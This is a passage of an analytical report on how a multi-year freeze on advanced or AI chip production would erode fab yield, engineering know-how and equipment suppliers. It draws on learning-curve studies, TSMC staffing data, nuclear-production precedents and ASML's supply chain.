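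The most detailed evidence of forgetting comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner built between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses the direct labour hours for each of the 250 aircraft. The hours fell along an ordinary learning curve until plane 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose during a recession in air travel, as Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and kept rising even after production picked up. A learning curve without forgetting fitted the first 112 planes well but fitted the full series poorly. Adding a single parameter for monthly retention cut the unexplained variation by more than three-quarters.

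He estimated monthly retention at 0.96, which leaves 61 percent of experience after a year. He attributed the loss more to changes in the workforce than to individual workers forgetting. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them. Its union contract also let senior staff move into better jobs as they opened, so filling one vacancy could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

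Combining Benkard's retention rate with Wright's 20 percent learning rate understates Benkard's result. He estimated retention and learning together and got a learning rate of 35 to 40 percent, because a firm that is always forgetting must learn faster to achieve the same decline in labour per plane. Using his estimates of both rates, a 36-month halt would leave Lockheed needing two and a half to three times as much labour per plane.

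Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, disputed this reading. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed McDonnell Douglas's costs in the 1980s, when it was building the MD-80, and thought economists had mistaken ordinary disruption for forgetting. According to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), they added strikes, parts shortages and the number of grounded aircraft to the model. They counted grounded aircraft because an airline short of spares may ask the manufacturer to take them from unfinished planes. The expanded model tracked the MD-80's costs closely without any organizational forgetting, and it left much less of the TriStar's costs to be explained by forgetting.

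They also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. They attributed this to assembly workers losing some skill while the supervisors and managers, who knew how to run the line, stayed.

The two sides disagree mainly about parts shortages. Benkard had already tested a strike as an explanation and rejected it, because Lockheed's strike came in late 1977, when it was building few planes anyway, and labour hours peaked in March 1980. Neither he nor Kleiner and colleagues had a direct record of parts shortages at Lockheed. Kleiner and colleagues used a substitute measure, so their evidence is stronger for the MD-80 than for the TriStar. A strike of a few months is also weak evidence about a freeze lasting years, since managers who stay on full pay through a strike may leave during a ban.

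Data from a car plant show more directly where the experience was held. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through several hundred assembly operations over one model year, after the manufacturer had redesigned both the car and the production line. Defects per car fell from about 70 to 20 in eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10 by the end of the year. Over the full year, each doubling of output cut the defect rate by about 19 percent.

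Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first. Their defect rate was lower than the first shift's from the start and stayed 5 to 10 percent lower on average. Absenteeism had only a small effect on defects. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the learning lay in the plant's equipment and organisation, where newcomers could use it immediately. Their data support this. A fifth of the assembly stations caused more than 80 percent of the defects, and the same stations tended to be bad on both shifts, so fixing one would help everyone who worked there.

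Levitt and colleagues also fitted the forgetting model and estimated a loss of 3 to 7 percent a week, which would leave almost nothing after three years. But adding the forgetting parameter barely improved the fit. The plant also never closed for long, so the data contain little evidence of what a halt does. Defects were highest on Mondays, which is consistent with some forgetting over the weekend. The second shift is more reliable evidence, but its workers learned by watching a running line, which staff returning after a full freeze would not have.

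Research in other industries suggests that know-how is lost mostly when people leave. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) found that staff turnover at ambulance companies caused about twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* is more relevant to yield because it studies quality, using 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16 percent of the gains that the suppliers had made through ordinary production, according to Cottrill Research's *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*. Those suppliers were still operating, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a shutdown would erase.

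The table applies the different retention rates to a 36-month halt, assuming a 20 percent learning rate throughout and a chip yield of 45 percent before the halt.

| Monthly retention | Basis | Experience left | Rise in unit cost | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Argote and colleagues, middle of range | 0.03% | 13-fold | 3% |
| 0.94 | Thompson, fastest forgetting | 11% | 105% | 22% |
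| 0.96 | Benkard | 23% | 60% | 28% |
| 0.97 | Thompson, slowest measured forgetting | 33% | 42% | 32% |
| 0.99 | Illustration | 70% | 12% | 40% |
| 1.00 | No forgetting | 100% | 0% | 45% |

The top row is not a believable forecast. Lockheed's first TriStar took only six times as much labour as the one that took the least, and a firm that has stopped for three years should not be much worse than a beginner. The formula sets no limit on how much learning a halt can erase, so it becomes less trustworthy the longer the halt.

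### Where a fab keeps its experience

Almost all of these estimates come from manual work. A TriStar assembly could occupy a worker for four weeks, so some tasks came up only rarely and a new hire had few chances to practise. Modern fabs move wafers between machines automatically. Benkard writes that workers in aircraft and shipbuilding get faster through repetition, while most learning in semiconductors comes from engineers who study the output and keep making small changes to the process. He adds that the type of learning may affect how long the experience lasts.

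Much of a fab's experience is therefore recorded. A recipe specifies the gases, temperatures, pressures and times for each step. The fab also stores the settings of every machine, the results of past inspections, and the software that adjusts one step to compensate for errors in another. These records do not fade by 4 percent a month, and an owner who backed them up before a freeze would still have them all at the end.

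The files may no longer fit the machines, though. Two etching machines of the same model behave slightly differently, so engineers tune each one separately. Idle machines decay over several years, a technician may replace a pump, or a supplier may change how it purifies a chemical. The engineers then have to start from the stored setting and search again for the value that works. They would probably search faster than the first time because they would have a record of the causes they had already found. How much faster depends on whether the engineers who wrote the record are still there to interpret it.

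If drifted machines are the main problem, the learning-curve formula describes a fab badly, because it assumes that each idle month removes the same share of the remaining learning. Drift would depend more on how well the owner maintained the machines, and a good part of it might come from the first shutdown and restart, whether the stop lasted one year or four.

After the 2011 earthquake stopped Renesas' Naka factory, test chips matched the old quality within about three months, which is some evidence on how much yield a halt erases. At Argote and colleagues' retention rate of 0.80, three months of forgetting would have raised costs by about a quarter, which Renesas should have noticed. At Benkard's rate of 0.96, costs would have risen by only 4 percent, too little to tell apart from normal variation. The Naka restart is therefore evidence against the fastest forgetting rates, but it can't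 distinguish among the slower ones.

Studies of learning in the chip industry don't help much either. The best known is Irwin and Klenow's 1994 study of memory chips. Benkard groups its results with those that resemble the first half of the TriStar data, when a learning curve without forgetting still fit. A growing industry would be expected to show this pattern even if its firms were forgetting. Benkard points out that when output is smooth, the same data can fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent rate with 5 percent forgetting. An analyst can tell the two apart only if production falls sharply, and at the leading edge that has seldom happened for long.

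For a warm fab that kept its engineers and maintained its machines, monthly retention near 0.99 is a more reasonable guess than 0.96. At that rate, the fab would lose around a tenth of its good chips per wafer after three years and recover most of them within a year or so of restarting. A fab that had dismissed its staff or shut down cold could do much worse, perhaps as badly as a new plant learning the process for the first time, though neither guess is based on measurements.

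### Phone chips on the same lines

If a freeze covered only AI chips, fabs would keep much of their experience by making other chips. Defect density depends mainly on the machines and the recipe, which are the same for phone processors. A particle from a dirty chamber is as likely to land on a phone chip as on an AI chip. Engineers can locate defects even more precisely with small chips, because each failed chip marks a smaller area of the wafer.

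The forgetting formula gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to keep making other chips. If AI chips took 30 percent of the wafers on a process and nothing replaced them, then after 36 months with monthly retention of 0.96, experience would be at 77 percent of its old level and unit cost would be 9 percent higher. A complete halt would raise unit cost by 60 percent. If AI chips had taken 80 percent of the wafers, experience would fall to 38 percent and unit cost would rise by 36 percent. The true share varies by node, and a foundry would try to fill the empty slots with other customers' chips.

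Those figures probably understate the benefit of continuing some production, because the formula counts only volume. It treats a process running at one-tenth of its old output as losing almost as much experience as one that has stopped. In a real fab, engineers can use even a small, steady flow of wafers to tell when a machine has drifted and correct it before another fault hides the problem. A small flow would add few new improvements, but it might preserve most of the old ones. The same would apply under a cap on AI chips that still allowed some production on every line.

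But phone makers wouldn't stay on the same node for the whole freeze. After four years, phone processors might have left N3, and the foundry might have converted some of its N3 machines to newer processes. AI companies could then move to a newer node where phone chip production had reduced defects, if they redesigned their processors for it. Learning on the older process would matter less, just as N10 mattered to TSMC mostly for what it contributed to N7.

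Foundries would also have less reason to keep improving yield. Cutting defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 defects per cm² raises the output of good 1 cm² chips by 5 percent, and of good 8 cm² chips by 49 percent before salvage. Without customers for very large chips, a foundry might reasonably stop at a defect density that suited phone chips and move its engineers to other work. The yield of AI chips after the freeze would then be no worse than before it, but lower than it would have been without the freeze.

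Some learning is also specific to the product. At the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, each new variant of the same car began with a high defect rate although the workers and equipment were unchanged. The second variant took four weeks to match the first, and the third still had about 16 defects per car, against 8 for the others, in the last 12 weeks of the model year. Starting the third also raised the first variant's defects by almost 30 percent for a few weeks. Similarly, Benkard found that at Lockheed only about 70 percent of the experience from one TriStar model carried over to a version with a shorter fuselage. An AI processor has wiring patterns that phone chips lack, and some of its faults would appear only when the fab started making it again. The fab would have to relearn how to fix these in addition to any recovery in defect density, but judging by the car plant, that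 could take weeks or months rather than years.

Phone production would do least for the steps that phones don't use. HBM makers build the memory cells much as they build ordinary memory, so that skill would survive, but they stack the chips mainly for AI processors. Packaging the processor with its memory is also done mainly for AI. A package with one processor and eight HBM stacks has nine parts to attach. If each attachment succeeds 99 percent of the time, 91 percent of the packages work. At 97 percent, only 76 percent do, and most failures waste a good processor along with its memory. The stacking and packaging lines would lose nearly all their volume in an AI-chip freeze, unless the rules allowed some production to replace worn-out chips, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues does.

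## Engineers and knowledge that is not written down

How much yield a halt erases depends largely on whether the engineers stay. An owner can keep machines warm and back up every recipe, but an engineer with nothing to do for four years can take another job, and some of what she knows leaves with her. She may recognise from the pattern of dead chips on a wafer which machine has drifted, or know which colleague solved the same fault two years ago. Skills like these, which people and teams have never written down, are called tacit knowledge.

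### Who runs a leading-edge process

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. About 44,700 were professionals, the category that covers its engineers, and 24,900 were technicians. Half of all staff had a master's degree. Their average age was 36 and their average service was nearly nine years, so an employee with average service joined around 2017 and has seen the launch of N7, N5, N3 and N2. But TSMC had only 65,133 permanent employees in 2021, so at least 28 percent of the present staff joined over the next four years.

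Those totals include people at old fabs, in packaging and in offices. Foundries don't publish how many people know a particular node, but TSMC's Arizona site gives a rough idea. *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈*, an article in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, reports that TSMC expects to need nearly 6,000 people there once three fabs are running, or about 2,000 per fab. That figure leaves out the researchers in Taiwan who developed the process.

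Training a technician takes one to two years. World Journal describes paid apprenticeships in Arizona that last 12 to 18 months for technicians who look after pipes, power and chemical supply, and 18 to 24 months for those who maintain the machines or run the process. TSMC and local universities also offer courses lasting 5 to 18 weeks, but graduates get only a certificate and a job interview. There seems to be no comparable figure for process engineers, who start with a degree and then need to see many faults before their judgement is reliable.

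Most of this learning happens at work. Under a rule described in TSMC's sustainability report, staff should get 70 percent of their development from experience, 20 percent from feedback and coaching, and 10 percent from courses. Formal training averaged 90 hours per employee in 2025, a little over two working weeks. The company had also certified 16,126 employees as "buddies" who help new recruits settle in. During a full freeze, staff could still take courses but would stop gaining experience on the job.

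An aging workforce would not be much of a problem. If TSMC hired nobody for ten years and nobody left, its average employee would be 46, and the company's retirement age is 67, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Warns of Engineer Shortage* (2026). Replacing people might be harder after a very long freeze. TSMC's chairman told shareholders that Taiwan's low birth rate could eventually leave the country short of engineers and technicians. Births there fell by 30 percent between 2021 and 2025, but children born in those years won't be old enough to work as fab engineers until the mid-2040s.

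### How fast a team shrinks

If a share $a$ of the staff leaves each year and the company hires no replacements, the share left after $t$ years is

$$S = (1-a)^t$$

TSMC's figures give a range for $a$. The company lost 2.9 percent of its staff in 2025. The rate was 6.8 percent in 2021, when 17.6 percent of new recruits left, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Employee Turnover Rate Soared to 17.6% in 2021*. But these people had work to do, and nobody has measured how quickly engineers leave an idle fab, so the table's rates for idle fabs are guesses.

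| Situation | Leave each year | Left after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work, TSMC in 2025 | 3% | 94% | 86% | 74% |
| Idle, full pay | 7% | 86% | 70% | 48% |
| Idle, reduced pay | 15% | 72% | 44% | 20% |
| Idle, little pay | 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 60% dismissed at once, the rest on reduced pay | 15% | 29% | 18% | 8% |

A team can fail long before the last person leaves, because its members have different skills. Suppose a process depends on 100 separate skills, such as tuning one type of etching machine, and five people know each one. If people leave at random, the chance that all five have gone is $(1-S)^5$, where $S$ is the fraction of staff who remain. If 15 percent leave each year, 44 percent of the staff remain after five years, but about five of the 100 skills are lost. After ten years, about 33 are lost. On full pay, with 7 percent leaving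 each year, the fab would lose about four skills in ten years and probably none in five.

A fab needs nearly all its skills at once, because a wafer that goes through 95 good steps and five bad ones is scrap. Several people from one group may leave together to follow a former manager to another firm, and the people with the best offers tend to be those the fab needs most. This is partly offset at TSMC, where first-year recruits leave at about twice the average rate. A firm that had stopped hiring would soon have no first-year recruits, and the people who stayed would be more experienced than its headcount suggests.

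An owner can slow the losses by continuing to pay staff during the freeze. TSMC's pay and benefits average US$136,000 a year, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. At that rate, keeping 2,000 people at one fab would cost about $270 million a year, more than five times the earlier estimate for a warm fab's electricity. Keeping only the 500 people with the specialised skills in the example would cost about $70 million a year.

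TSMC could afford to keep paying idle staff for a while, since its profit in 2025 was more than four times what it spent on its whole workforce. But its pay depends heavily on profit. Bonuses and profit sharing in Taiwan came to NT$206 billion in 2025, a little over half of what TSMC spent worldwide on pay and benefits. If an idle foundry kept paying salaries but dropped the bonuses, many people's income would fall by something like half. Asia Business Daily attributes the fall in departures after 2021 to higher bonuses and dividends, so losing them would presumably push departures back up. Retaining staff would therefore mean replacing the bonuses too, and shareholders would have little reason to fund that if the freeze had no end date.

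Paying engineers during a freeze would keep them at the fab, but the fab would also need to run some wafers to keep their skills current, even if it sold none.

### Does the knowledge belong to the team?

David Krueger, who wants governments to dismantle the supply chain, argues that TSMC relies on very specialised knowledge that no single employee has. He thinks only the company as a team can make such advanced chips, and that this is why Chinese industrial spies have failed to copy them despite succeeding in other industries. The AI 2040 readers who want governments to break up the teams rely on the same idea.

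Krueger is almost certainly right that no individual knows the whole process. Someone who understands the etching machines rarely understands the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating equally well. The failure of espionage is weaker evidence than he suggests, because export controls have kept EUV machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, would lag even with a complete copy of TSMC's know-how.

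The readers' proposal depends on a stronger claim, that the knowledge cannot survive a break-up even if the people and records do. TSMC's staff have recorded a lot, registering 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about 50,000 a year. The company gives awards for good ones, so the total partly reflects how keen staff are to register them, and a written solution is of limited use to an engineer who can't tell which problem she has. About a third of TSMC's professionals also transferred or rotated within the company in 2025, and its fabs evidently coped. A team can therefore replace many of its members if the old ones are still nearby to answer questions.

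TSMC's Arizona site is the best available test of whether know-how can move. TSMC announced the site in 2020 and made its first test wafers there in April 2024, using its four-nanometre technology. By October the yield, or share of usable chips, was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune (2024), which cites a participant in a webinar given by the head of TSMC's American division. Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 the finance director said the yield was no worse than at the flagship fab in Taiwan. These are the company's own claims, and TSMC did not publish the defect data. Still, customers and shareholders would have noticed a fab that couldn't make working chips, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the plant now contributes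 to profits.

TSMC's Arizona plant reached its yield after the company sent staff from Taiwan. Before volume production began, Rest of World reported that the plant had about 2,200 employees, about half of them deployed from Taiwan. Those roughly 1,100 people were about 1.4 percent of TSMC's staff at the time. Arizona already had a chip industry, including Intel, but World Journal reports that local workers' skills suited older kinds of manufacturing and didn't meet the needs of a four-nanometre line.

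Moving the people caused friction. American engineers complained to Rest of World of rigid and counterproductive hierarchies, while Taiwanese veterans thought the Americans lacked dedication and obedience. TSMC postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because it struggled to find skilled staff to install the equipment and to negotiate with workers over safety and management, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. The delay may have been short, since IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) dates volume production to late 2024.

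TSMC's Arizona fab is fairly strong evidence against the idea that only the whole company can make these chips. A small fraction of its staff, working with an equal number of newcomers, ran a good line there within months of the first wafers. It is much weaker evidence about a team that has been apart for years. The engineers in Arizona came straight from working fabs, copied a process that TSMC had already debugged, and could ask colleagues in Taiwan when something went wrong. According to Kommersant, TSMC's finance director said that the most advanced technology will always start in Taiwan before the company transfers it abroad. After a full freeze, there would be no running fab to copy.

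Practice has not made the transfer easy. In September 2026, TSMC's co-chief operating officer was still describing a talent management gap in the company's overseas expansion (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). The apprenticeship programme in Arizona had trained about 130 people by the end of 2025, but the site will need thousands.

Dispersing the teams would slow a restart without making it impossible. A thousand former TSMC engineers, with the records and new machines, could probably rebuild a line, though they would need longer than the Arizona group did. To prevent this, governments would have to keep those people apart. That might work against a single country trying to build a secret fab, because it would have to recruit them while other countries were watching. It would do much less once governments had lifted the freeze, because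 companies could then hire the engineers openly.

### Long gaps in other industries

No leading-edge chip team has dispersed and later re-formed, but work on nuclear weapons and submarines has sometimes been interrupted for long periods. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgement that designers acquire by doing the work and pass on in person. If a whole generation stopped designing and trained no successors, they thought, the skill could die out, and nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. Later designers would have the old documents and the physics but would have to reinvent much of the craft. Part of their evidence was that countries that tried to copy existing weapons had found it slow, even with help.

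MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed that reinventing nuclear weapons would be closer to a new development project than to reading a manual, though they didn't claim it would be impossible. The experience of the weapons laboratories since then suggests that institutions can keep the skill for a long time if governments pay them to. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories still employ weapons designers. Gusterson (2005), who studied how Los Alamos and Livermore train their scientists, describes how the laboratories had to teach in other ways after they lost testing, their central experimental practice. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division that preserves and shares knowledge as the "information backbone" of its weapons programmes. A chip industry in a full freeze would need something similar, and nobody has yet proposed who would fund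 it.

Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads, is the best-known case of a lost production skill. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop making it and dismantle the plant, and many of the experienced staff later retired. Years afterwards the government needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that problems with Fogbank had delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, had spent $69 million addressing those problems.

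The GAO also wrote that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. The NNSA rejected this in an FAQ, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency said it had never lost the recipe, although the retirements had made it harder to build a new plant. It also said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and that the new material was as good as the old.

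Others blame management for the same events. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the GAO faulted the NNSA for not carrying out its own plan for managing the risk, and concludes that the programme was badly run rather than short of expertise. The Arms Control Association lists an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight among the causes. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that production came back once officials gave it some emphasis. All three groups opposed new warheads, and lost expertise was an argument for building them, so they had a reason to play down the loss. The NNSA had an equally obvious reason to deny that it had lost any knowledge.

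Both explanations fit the record, because a manager who wrongly assumes that old skills are still there will write an unrealistic timetable. The agency made the material again after a gap of about 15 years, even though it had lost both the plant and most of the people. The one-year delay is only the overrun on a schedule that already allowed time to build and start a new plant, so the full recovery took longer than a year.

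Restarting production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, took much longer. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver stopped making them in 1989 after federal agents raided it over environmental violations, and production never resumed there. Los Alamos produced a replacement pit that was certified for the stockpile in 2007, 18 years later. It made about 30 and then stopped, and the next pit approved for a warhead came only in October 2024. Congress wanted 80 a year by 2030, and officials have admitted they will miss that date. The United States could therefore make a good pit again long before it could make many. But most of the delay had causes other than lost knowledge. Thousands of old pits were available, governments changed their minds about whether they needed more, and buildings for handling plutonium are slow to design and approve.

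Britain's submarine shipyard at Barrow lost skills when it went years without a new submarine to design after the Vanguard class of the 1980s, and its workforce shrank severely. The government ordered the Astute class in 1997. The first boat entered service in 2010, about five years late, and the programme ran more than £1 billion over budget. From 2003, designers from the American submarine builder Electric Boat helped to rescue it. Lost skills were only part of the trouble, since the yard was also learning new design software and the Ministry of Defence had handed contractors much of its own oversight work. Britain still needed help from a country that had never stopped designing submarines, and after a worldwide full freeze chipmakers would have no such country to turn to.

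### Why chip engineers may be easier to bring back

Fogbank and the pits were out of production for 15 years or more, longer than most freezes would last. After a four-year freeze, most of the people who ran N3 would still be in their forties or younger. The weapons staff had often reached retirement age, and a retired engineer is much harder to rehire than one who has taken another job nearby.

The weapons industries also had a single customer, the government, which could let production lapse for a decade because it didn't need the product. When it wanted production again, it paid slowly, through annual budgets, and under secrecy rules that limited whom it could hire. After a freeze, TSMC, Samsung and Intel would all be trying to restart, with customers offering to pay in advance if demand for AI had survived. Chip engineers can also work for other employers. During the 2021 boom, TSMC was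 so worried about losing them that it wrote to key partners asking them not to hire its staff, and ASML also received such a request, according to Asia Business Daily.

An engineer who spends the freeze at an equipment maker, or at a fab making car chips, keeps much of her skill and can come back. Under the earlier assumptions, a team losing 15 percent of its people a year has 20 percent left after ten years, and 33 of its original 100 skills are missing. If a third of those who left return, the team is back to 46 percent of its original size and only about four skills are missing. Rehiring a minority of former staff would therefore fill most of the gaps, if they still remember enough to be useful.

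The new people would then have to learn from the old ones. In Arizona there was roughly one experienced employee from Taiwan for each of the others. If a fab kept to that ratio and newcomers took 18 months to become competent, the trained team could double every 18 months, and the time to rebuild it fully would be

$$T = 1.5 \times \log_2\frac{1}{S}$$

years. A team with 70 percent of its people left would need about nine months, and one with 44 percent nearly two years. With 20 percent left it would take three and a half years, which falls to about 20 months if a third of the leavers return. Those times assume that there are wafers to practise on, so they can't start until the restarted line is running. They also treat a technician after 18 months as equal to the person who left, which is probably too generous for process engineers.

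Having a single customer can be an advantage, though, because a government that wants to keep a weapons laboratory open can pay for it, as the US government has done for more than 30 years without a nuclear test. A listed foundry with no revenue answers to shareholders, who may prefer to cut the wage bill. Its staff are also free to leave for a software firm or a bank, which might pay them well enough that they never return.

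How many engineers leave for good would depend mostly on which work the freeze stopped. Under a freeze limited to AI chips, wafer-fab engineers could switch to making phone processors on the same lines, and the attrition model would hardly apply to them. People who stack HBM or package AI processors would have fewer places to go. In an output-only freeze, process researchers would keep their jobs, but many volume production staff would lose theirs. A foundry could transfer some of those production staff to its research lines, as TSMC already does in normal years.

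A full freeze would also eliminate many jobs at related companies. ASML and the other equipment makers would have few machines to sell or service just as thousands of engineers came looking for work. When the freeze ended, those firms would be short of experienced people too and would compete with the fabs to hire them.

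## Equipment and materials suppliers without orders

Even a fab with all its old staff needs wafers, chemicals, gases and spare parts from other companies to make chips, and it needs new machines to make many more chips than before. A freeze would cut orders for all these suppliers. Shortages of materials or parts after the freeze would slow fabs' return to their old output. If only new machines were short, fabs might regain their old output on time but then grow too slowly to catch up with the trend expected without a freeze.

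### What a leading-edge fab buys

ASML doesn't publish the share of its sales that depends on leading-edge fabs, but other figures give a range. ASML's *Strategic report* puts its 2025 net sales at €32.7 billion. About €8.2 billion of that came from upgrades and maintenance, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, which leaves €24.5 billion for machines. EUV machines made up 48 percent of machine sales, according to *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026), or 36 percent of ASML's total. Only makers of advanced chips buy EUV machines, and they also buy ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines, which still do most of the patterning on a 3nm chip, so 36 percent is a minimum. China accounted for 29 percent of sales, and export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, so the leading-edge share can't be much above 70 percent.

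ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from Carl Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment arm of the German optics company Zeiss. It bought €4.41 billion worth in 2025, according to *Без Zeiss не было бы современных чипов* (2026), a Russian news report. That is nearly nine-tenths of Zeiss SMT's revenue, which Zeiss reported as €5.055 billion for the financial year to September 2025. Zeiss as a whole is less exposed. Its *Report of the Supervisory Board* gives total revenue of €11.896 billion, more than half of which came from medical equipment, measuring instruments and other products that a freeze wouldn't affect.

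Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate the market for machines that etch wafers and deposit films on them. KLA, also American, leads in inspection equipment. These companies also sell to memory makers and older fabs, and they earn a good deal from spare parts and service.

Most of the shares in the table are rough guesses, because few suppliers separate leading-edge sales from the rest.

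| Supplies | Main companies | Share of sales from leading-edge fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | 36 to 70% |
| Lithography optics | Zeiss SMT | Similar to ASML's, nearly all through ASML |
| Etching, deposition, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron, KLA | Perhaps half |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Perhaps a third of photoresist sales |
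| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Perhaps a fifth of wafer sales |
| Gases | Linde, Air Liquide | Under 10%, since the whole chip industry is about a tenth |
| Packaging materials | Ajinomoto, Ibiden | A few percent at Ajinomoto, mainly a food company; much more at Ibiden |

A full halt at the leading edge would therefore threaten Zeiss SMT but hardly affect Linde. But a large parent company doesn't guarantee supply. Ajinomoto, a food company, makes an insulating film that most advanced chip packages need, and it could close that line without much damage to its business.

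A freeze on AI chips alone would be much milder for most of these companies. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, the analyst Ben Bajarin estimates that AI chips used less than 0.2 percent of the wafers started in 2024 but brought in about 20 percent of the industry's revenue. Wafer makers would therefore lose very few sales. Suppliers for HBM stacking and AI packaging would be most at risk.

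### Why toolmakers lose more than fabs

A fab buys machines to replace worn-out ones and to expand. If it owns $K$ tools, replaces a share $d$ of them each year and expands by a share $g$, its yearly orders are

$$\text{orders} = (g + d) \times K$$

Suppose a chipmaker owns 1,000 tools, and each year it replaces 10 percent of them and expands by 20 percent. It orders 300 tools a year. When it stops expanding, it makes as many chips as before, but its orders drop to 100, a fall of two-thirds. If it then cuts output by a tenth, it needs only 900 tools, so it can retire the 100 oldest without replacing them, and its orders fall to zero that year.

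The faster the industry was growing before the freeze, the more tool orders would fall. In the hypothetical case from the first section, where output grew 41 percent a year until a cap held it flat, orders would drop by 80 percent.

Companies further back in the chain lose even more. A toolmaker that used to sell 300 tools a year and now sells 100 has three times the factory equipment it needs. If that equipment also wears out at 10 percent a year, the toolmaker won't have to buy any more for over ten years, so its own machinery suppliers would get no orders from it.

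A halt to AI chips could also hurt toolmakers through the memory market. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that a gigabyte of HBM can take three or four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DDR5 memory. If memory makers switched those wafers back to DDR5, they would get several times as many gigabytes from them. Prices would probably fall, and memory makers would have little reason to buy machines for years. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's machine revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

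When the freeze ended, tool orders would jump by more than chip output. In the hypothetical case, chipmakers would have to grow 78 percent a year from 2034 to return to trend by 2040. For every 100 tools they owned, they would order 51 a year before the freeze, 10 a year during it and 88 in the first year after it. Toolmakers would therefore have to increase production almost ninefold in that first year, then by another 78 percent each year.

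ASML's recent growth suggests that toolmakers couldn't expand fast enough to meet demand after a freeze. Customers want more machines than ASML can build, and it expects to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. It plans to add 30 percent to its capacity in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028. If toolmakers kept all their old factories through the freeze, restarted at 51 tools a year and grew 30 percent a year, they would need two years to reach 88. By then, chipmakers on the return-to-trend path would want about 280.

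Better machines would close part of that gap. ASML's current EUV model handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, and Tom's Hardware notes that upgrades to installed machines add capacity much sooner than new machines do. Chipmakers could also order machines during the freeze and store them, if the rules allowed it. Without that stockpile, the growth in the return-to-trend column looks out of reach, because equipment supply would limit chip output growth to perhaps 30 to 50 percent a year.

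### How a supplier decays

ASML is better placed than most suppliers to survive a freeze. If every customer outside China stopped buying, which is harsher than most proposals, it would still have about €9.5 billion in sales. At the 2025 gross margin of 52.8 percent, its gross profit would be about €5 billion, just above the €4.7 billion it spent on research that year. The margin would shrink as its factories produced less, so ASML would have to cut research or borrow. But it wouldn't collapse immediately, and governments that wanted the option of restarting would have an obvious company to support.

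A toolmaker without orders would probably cut staff first. It would stop hiring, then dismiss assembly workers and some of the service engineers who maintain machines at customers' fabs. ASML says in its annual report that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually not available from other industries, and that its products take longer to learn as they become more complex.

Next, toolmakers would close production lines. A company with orders for a fifth of its capacity has no reason to heat and clean the rest, and it might sell the surplus equipment. Chipmakers also sell equipment they don't need. Rasgon says Intel scrapped tools for an older generation of chips and sold them "for pennies on the dollar", which he thinks partly explains why Intel later ran short of capacity.

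The loss of the suppliers' own suppliers would be the hardest to repair. About 80 percent of the bill of materials for ASML's machines comes from other companies, and ASML has around 5,100 suppliers. Many parts have only one source, especially in EUV machines, where ASML considers a second supplier too expensive to be practical. A small firm that makes a valve or a ceramic part for ASML might move to medical or aerospace work, or its owner might retire.

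Even a low rate of departures could matter. If 2 percent of those suppliers left the trade each year, about 400 would be gone after four years. If one in ten of them had been the only maker of some part, ASML would need new sources for 40 parts before it could ship a complete machine. Both rates are only illustrative, and ASML could keep critical firms in business by funding them, as it already funds suppliers in a boom. By the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss SMT €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics, to finance expansion.

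A small flow of orders would prevent much of this decay. If EUV orders fell by 80 percent, as in the hypothetical case, ASML would still build about 13 machines a year. Every supplier would keep making its part, though with far fewer people, and so would keep some of the practice that a complete halt would end.

### The order of a restart

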